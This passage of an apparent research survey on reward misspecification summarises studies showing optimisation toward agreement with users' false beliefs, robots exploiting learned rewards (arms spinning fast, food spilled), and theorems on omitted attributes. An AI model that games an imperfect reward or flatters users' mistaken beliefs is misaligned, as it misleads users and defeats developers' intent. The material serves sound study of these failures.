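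A reward that omits an attribute can therefore still be useful, but it becomes risky when the correlation fails among the highest-scoring responses, or when the model in training produces responses unlike those in the preference data. Shapira and colleagues show that rare responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction in which behaviour changes as optimization gets stronger. They mainly study agreement with users' false beliefs. Rewards that favoured such agreement were common in their experiments, and optimizing them changed behaviour in every configuration.

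Srivastava and colleagues varied the strength of selection by having their reward model and an ordinary one each choose the best of 4 to 32 responses. GPT-4 then compared the choices. With 4 responses, their model's choice won 28.1% of comparisons, the ordinary model's won 13.9%, and the rest were tied. With 32, their model's choice won 44.8% and the ordinary model's won 21.9%. Stronger selection made ties rarer, but their model won about 67% of the untied comparisons in both cases, so the ordinary model's disadvantage did not grow by this measure.

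### Learned rewards in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that an accurate learned reward can fail badly. They used the known true rewards of three simulated robot tasks to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

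| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the robot that did worse, so poor optimization did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, the inputs included distractor features, such as the speed of the arm's joints, that did not affect the true reward. Joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, and the robot learned to spin its arm very fast.

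Removing distractors from the reaching task improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. This supports sparse models, as long as they drop the right features. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the main error involved a relevant feature. Most of the training movements approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favoured moving the spoon further in that direction, even to behind the person's head.

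Another experiment is closer to the case of a dropped attribute. When the reward model could not observe what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% with full information. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the failures came from the effect of the missing information on the learned reward.

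Collecting comparisons during training did not solve the problem. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten movements from the latest robot, labelled new pairs that included them, and updated the reward and the robot. After 50 rounds, the reward's test error was still very low, but the robot still performed poorly. They did not choose pairs specifically to separate relevant features from distractors, so this did not test the targeted selection described above.

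### Attributes that compete for limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain assumptions, omitting any attribute from a reward can eventually be harmful. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine optimizes a reward that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase indefinitely.

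Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there, because the machine can always gain a little reward by taking resources from an attribute that the reward ignores. The loss may be small if the lowest value is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition for an unlimited loss, which is roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or very bad. Optimizing any incomplete reward then eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

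The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the reward is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality, maximizing it gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility first rises and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the reward includes.

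The assumption of competition can hold even for attributes that have a strong positive correlation among ordinary responses, such as "informative" and "thorough". Once an assistant has used all the available space, it can cover more points only by saying less about each.

A reward can also go wrong without competition. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal leads a machine to stay at that goal instead of pursuing the final one. Thoroughness could be such a goal if people want it only because it helps them learn something.

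Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that increases in a suitable reward are real gains. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. The second is for a person to update the reward as the world changes, each time including the attributes that matter most then. They prove that this gives steady improvement as long as the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. The equivalent for a preference model would be to collect human choices on the assistant's latest responses and refit the weights before training continues. The refit would consider all the candidate attributes, including those that an earlier fit dropped.
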